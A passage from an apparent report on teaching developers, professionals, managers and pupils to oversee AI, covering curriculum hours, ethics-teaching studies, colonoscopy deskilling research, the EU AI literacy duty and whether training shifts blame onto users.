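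Funders can also test whether their grants make a difference. The British Academy already uses a lottery to choose among small-grant applications that reviewers consider good enough. If the NSF did this for human-centred AI projects, it could compare the winners with the losers five years later.

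## Changing what developers, professionals and the public are taught

Grants for testing AI with its users require people who know how to run such tests, and a computer science degree may teach very little about this. The main international guidelines for these degrees, CS2023, come from the Association for Computing Machinery, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Their *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) sets out 270 hours of class time that every computer science student should have, including eight hours on human–computer interaction (the study of how people use software) and 18 on society, ethics and the profession.

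| Subject | Core hours in 2013 | Required hours in CS2023 | Further recommended hours in CS2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–computer interaction | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Society, ethics and the profession | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Artificial intelligence | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 41 | 55 | 145 |
| All subjects | 308 | 270 | No fixed total |

Eight hours is about a fifth of a typical course, which has about 40 hours of classes. Departments can add the recommended hours, but they choose which subjects to teach in that depth. CS2023 describes three sample specialisms, and only the one in applications development includes human–computer interaction. A student who specialises in software development could graduate with only eight hours on the subject and later build the screen on which a doctor reads a diagnosis.

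The guidelines give more attention to ethics. All three specialisms include it, and nearly every technical subject now has a unit on social and ethical questions. Those units have no required hours of their own, so teachers can spread the 18 hours across their courses.

Human–computer interaction gets few required hours because other topics also need time. The core curriculum grew from 280 hours in 2001 to 308 in 2013, more than some departments could fit in. ACM, IEEE Computer Society and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that CS2023 kept the required topics to a minimum. Human–computer interaction kept its eight hours even though the total shrank.

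### Separate courses, modules and projects

US universities must teach some of this material to keep their degrees accredited. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025) cites the accreditor ABET's rules, which require courses to cover the "local and global impacts of computing solutions on individuals, organizations, and society". A department can teach this in a separate course, in modules within technical courses, or in projects with real users.

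A separate course gives a specialist a whole term with the students. But students may see it as unrelated to their real work, and the professor who teaches machine learning can leave the subject to somebody else.

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started in 2017, puts ethics into technical courses. Philosophers work with a course's professor to design a module, usually one class and an assignment. Students in a machine-learning course might discuss discrimination while they learn the methods that can cause it. This shows them that ethics is part of their subject. However, the programme needs enough philosophers who can talk to engineers, and one class leaves no time to watch anybody use a product.

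Projects for outside organisations give students experience with real users. Since 1995, teams of students in Purdue University's EPICS programme have designed products for local schools, charities and other organisations. The work is slow and hard to schedule, because a charity's needs don't follow the academic calendar. Khan, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers*, also want engineers to design with the people their systems affect, and criticise courses for treating ethics as an add-on. They draw on their own reflections as teachers, students and engineers, and have no data on what graduates go on to do.

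Evaluations of ethics teaching mostly measure what students think or say soon afterwards. A 2009 meta-analysis by Alison Antes and colleagues pooled 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found a modest overall effect. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported in 2022 that ethics modules embedded in computer science courses made students more interested in ethical questions and more confident about dealing with them.

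Interest and confidence may not change decisions. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers short workplace dilemmas. Telling some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers. The experiment shows that knowing the principles isn't enough, though it doesn't show that courses fail, because a reminder is much weaker than a course.

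The study that came closest to measuring later behaviour at work was a 2016 survey of 523 former EPICS students, with follow-up interviews of 27. Many said the projects had prepared them for their jobs, for example by teaching them to work with clients. But they were judging their own preparation, and people who valued the programme may have been more likely to reply. None of these studies checked whether graduates later tested their products with users or built ones that people could control. A university could find out by asking former students for the test plans of their latest products and comparing the plans of those who took a project course with the plans of those who didn't.

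Until somebody does this, the best argument for projects is that people learn to run user tests by running them.

### A course assignment with planted errors

A machine-learning course could include a project in which teams of four build a tool that labels emails as genuine or fraudulent, with the user making the final decision. The subject suits beginners because the right answers are known and a mistake in the test harms nobody.

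1. Watch three office workers sort their email, with their permission, and note what they check before they trust a message.
2. Build the tool and its screen. Write down where the training emails came from and which kinds the tool gets wrong.
3. Ask ten volunteers to judge 50 emails each with the tool's help. Plant ten wrong labels in each set, half of them on fraudulent emails that the tool calls genuine.
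4. Change the design and repeat the test with ten new volunteers.
5. Report the errors people caught and the correct labels they rejected, for both designs.

Invented results show what students might learn from this:

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels caught | 38 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Correct labels rejected | 24 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| d′ (ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones) | 1.25 | 1.16 |

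The new screen seems to have made people more suspicious of every label, and they are no better at telling wrong labels from correct ones. A team that counted only the errors caught would miss this and report a success. With ten volunteers for each design, even the small fall in d′ could be due to chance. The teacher should give marks for recognising these problems, and none for a favourable result, or teams will keep trying until they get one.

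The assignment could fill the eight required hours, with two each for observing users, designing screens, running the test and analysing the results. A class of 100 students makes 25 teams, which need 500 volunteer sessions in total. If students volunteer for each other, each takes part in five 15-minute sessions, or 75 minutes in total. Classmates know more about software than most office workers do, so every team should also recruit a few outsiders. One label in five is wrong in the test, a much higher error rate than in a good product, so students should expect real users to be less alert than their volunteers.

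### Whether doctors lose skill when they work with AI

Professionals who can already check an AI system may lose that skill by relying on it. The best-known evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It examined the work of 19 doctors who had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

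The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The true fall was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations they did with AI. Comparing only the examinations from those months would suggest that AI raised the detection rate by three percentage points. But before the doctors had AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations, though the difference between that rate and 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors whom it had already made less careful.

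The study can't prove that AI caused the fall. Poland paused its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have had less time for each one, but the researchers had no data on how long examinations lasted. The clinics that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which is what would happen if those rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more to patients, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against blaming AI alone.

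Even if AI was the cause, three months seems a short time for doctors who averaged almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the software searching with them. The two problems need different remedies, because practice restores a lost skill but does little for someone who isn't using a skill they have.

A later trial in Norway supports that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth, including adenomas) of 5 mm or more.

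| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the clinics removed the software than before they introduced it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI has gone. If so, a hospital whose software breaks down for months has less reason to worry than one that uses AI every day and relies on doctors to notice what it misses.

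The Norwegian result does not quite rule out a loss as large as the Polish one among experienced doctors, because the uncertainty range runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of extra practice by the last stage, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that stage.

Two other studies found no harm. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, described by Pedersen and colleagues, found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI arrived, and that the best doctors kept improving. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better work without it, but the study compared only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning,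 found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk but not an established effect of AI on professionals, and employers should measure it in their own staff.

### Training that might preserve skill

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still fell, though AI may not have caused the fall. Doctors may also need feedback, such as a colleague reviewing the recordings and pointing out what they missed.

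Research on pilots suggests which skills need practice. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to handle the controls had mostly survived years of using the autopilot. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of where they were without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. An employer who applied this finding would have staff spend less time on routine cases without the software and more on reaching a diagnosis themselves or recognising when the software is wrong.

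Another method is to let people experience the automation's failures during training. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues did this in a 2008 experiment with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with help from a system that diagnosed faults. All of them knew that the system could be wrong, but only half saw it fail in training. That half later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still incompletely, and the training did not rule out following a wrong diagnosis. The experiment was small, and it tested people soon after training, so the effect might fade. Employers still have a reason to replace a slide about automation bias with an hour of practice in handling planted errors.

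Medical training has begun to take up these ideas. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. The society says doctors should be competent without AI before they use it, learn about the biases it can produce, and never rely on it alone. It also says clinics should monitor detection rates before, during and after introducing a system, and consider removing it if the rates get worse. Clinics may also need a period without AI to see what their doctors can still do.

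At least 90% of the experts who voted agreed with each of the six recommendations, but there is little other evidence for them. Mori and colleagues found no prospective studies to base the curriculum on, and no study of how to train doctors to work with AI. They could not say whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning to manage without it.

A small clinic has too few cases for monitoring. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided examinations from before AI was introduced and another 820 from after. Each of the Polish clinics did about 200 in the three months before the introduction. Clinics could pool their figures to detect a general problem, and use planted errors or recorded cases to check individual doctors.

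### What business schools could teach

Doctors can practise working without AI only if their managers leave time for it in the rota. Managers also decide caseloads, staffing and what happens to people who overrule the software, and many learnt to think about such choices at business school.

There is some evidence that business education affects how managers treat staff. In a 2022 study, Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire examined firms in the United States and Denmark after a manager with a business degree took charge. Within five years, wages were 6% lower in the American firms and 3% lower in the Danish ones than they would otherwise have been. Output and investment grew no faster. The economists think that business schools teach managers to share less of the profit with workers. Firms that wanted to cut wages may also have chosen such managers, although the researchers tried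 to allow for this. The study did not examine AI.

Business schools are adding AI courses quickly. In 2025 the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania announced a major in AI for business that includes a course on accountable AI. A course like that could use the refund agent described earlier. Students would first see only that having staff approve the agent's proposals takes 17 fewer hours per 1,000 claims than having them look at each claim first. Most would choose the faster version, and would then learn that it leads to 21 more mistakes.

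At $30 an hour, the extra 17 hours cost $510 and prevent 21 mistakes, or about $24 each. If a wrong refusal loses a customer who would have brought in $100 of profit, the slower version pays for itself. If most customers give up without complaining and still come back, the cheaper version makes more money, and students have to say whether they would still choose it. They should also work out how many staff the agent needs at its busiest time of year, because an average week doesn't show the days when nobody has time to check.

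### The EU's AI literacy duty

The EU's AI Act also requires employers to teach the staff who use AI. Under Article 4, from February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. AI literacy means the knowledge needed to use an AI system sensibly and recognise its limits and risks. The duty covers AI systems in general, including office chatbots as well as hiring tools.

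In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop this duty. The Commission and national governments would have encouraged companies to act instead of requiring them to. The Council, which represents member states' governments, also favoured encouragement. The Parliament wanted to keep a legal duty, and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

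The compromise took effect on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take "measures to support" the development of AI literacy among their staff. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this a binding obligation of means, so companies must make an effort, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) agrees that the law requires no specific outcome. Mondaq (2026) lists training for particular jobs, internal guidance and regular awareness sessions as suitable measures.

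Supporters of a softer rule wanted to reduce companies' paperwork, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* explains. They also had a practical point, because there is no test for whether a receptionist who uses a chatbot has reached a "sufficient level". A company could have trained everyone and still not known whether it had complied. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German AI teaching platform AI Campus, welcomed the compromise as pragmatic.

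In January, the EU's two data protection bodies argued that organisations that build and use AI should stay responsible for teaching their own staff (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Public campaigns could add to this training but not replace it, since a government can't explain how a particular employer's hiring tool goes wrong. Organisations can also easily meet a duty to train staff with poor training if no result is required.

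Suppose a retailer shows all 2,000 of its employees a 20-minute video about AI. This takes 667 hours of working time and probably meets the company's legal duty. The law also allows the company to spend those hours on the 80 people who supervise its AI refund agent. Each of them would get more than eight hours of practice at spotting planted errors, but this training is harder to document than the video.

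The revision probably changed less than the headlines suggested, because the old wording also required only companies' best efforts. Requiring an effort is reasonable for most staff, but the law could require a result for overseers, since an employer can measure how many errors they catch. The Act still separately requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, but that rule doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the weaker duty is the Act's only training rule for them.

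### Schools

Most people affected by AI decisions will never attend an employer's course about them. In 2024 UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published two frameworks for schools, one with 12 AI competencies for students and one with 15 for teachers. Both start with a "human-centred mindset", which includes understanding that people decide what AI does and remain accountable for it.

The AILit Framework, which the European Commission and the OECD published as a draft in May 2025, describes 22 competences for primary and secondary pupils. They include deciding whether a task is suitable for AI. A teacher could cover that without a computer by asking a class which parts of running a school library they would hand over to AI and who should hear complaints.

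Neither framework is a curriculum, and governments are free to ignore both. The OECD may have more influence through PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, which is due to assess media and AI literacy in 2029. Pupils will work with simulated websites, social media and AI tools, so the test should measure what they do as well as what they know. Some governments will change their teaching to improve their PISA rankings. That will help only if the test rewards the right skills. For example, it could include some correct AI answers, so that pupils can't do well just by distrusting everything.

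### Full timetables, too few teachers and changing tools

Adding a subject to a full timetable means taking something out. The email assignment avoids this if it replaces an existing one, since most machine-learning courses already ask students to build a classifier and mark it on accuracy. The class has a little less time to improve the model, but students still learn to build one.

Finding teachers is harder. UNESCO found in 2022 that only seven countries had frameworks or programmes to teach teachers about AI. At universities, promotion also depends mainly on research, so a lecturer who spends a term redesigning a course may damage their career. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein, 2026) describes an earlier reform of science teaching that dealt with this by paying departments to hire recent PhDs to help professors rebuild their courses.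 A computing department could hire someone trained in user research on the same terms. It could also count a redesigned course towards promotion if the lecturer measures what students learnt and shares the materials.

Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein also report that handing out materials or giving orders from the top has rarely changed teaching for long, so CS2023 may not do so by itself. They call generative AI an "arrival technology" because students were using it before teachers had any evidence about it. New kinds of calculator appeared about ten years apart, which gave schools time to adjust, but an AI tool can be out of date before the end of term. They therefore advise teachers to build courses around ways of learning instead of particular tools, to try things on a small scale and to involve students. This advice needs testing elsewhere, because it comes from physics teaching and their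 example is a series of workshops in their own department.

To keep control of AI, people need to learn skills that will still be useful when today's chatbots are replaced. These include planting errors to see whether they are caught, counting both false positives and false negatives, and asking whom the mistakes harm. Instructions for a particular chatbot's menus may be useful for only a few months.

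### Whether training moves the blame to users

Training is often cheaper for a company than redesigning a product, and it produces a signed record of who attended. When an overseer later misses an error, the company can say that it taught them what to look for. Critics of AI training fear that this lets companies treat design faults as user mistakes, leaving users in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, where people take the blame for failures they had little control over.

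Workplace safety engineers rank remedies by reliability. They put training below removing a hazard or building a guard around it, because a guard still works when people are tired.

An experiment in a Turkish secondary school shows how much design can do without training users. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils different kinds of help with their maths practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers, with guidance from teachers built in, largely removed this harm, even though the pupils had no lessons in AI literacy.

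But the 737 MAX shows that withholding training can also protect a company at users' expense. Its pilots needed a safer aircraft and needed to know about MCAS, its automated flight-control software. Design can't replace some kinds of knowledge. For example, a radiologist who can't recognise a bleed can't correct software that misses one.

Providers should first fix what they can in the design, then use training to deal with what is left. Employers can check that they have done so by testing both remedies. In the admissions example, a screen that initially hid the score raised the number of errors officers caught from 11 of 40 to 26. If the provider offers a training day instead, and trained officers catch 16 errors with the old screen, the university should insist on the new screen and then test whether training adds anything. If the provider refuses to change the screen, the university should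 keep the test results, so that an officer who later misses an error can show that the provider knew of a better design.
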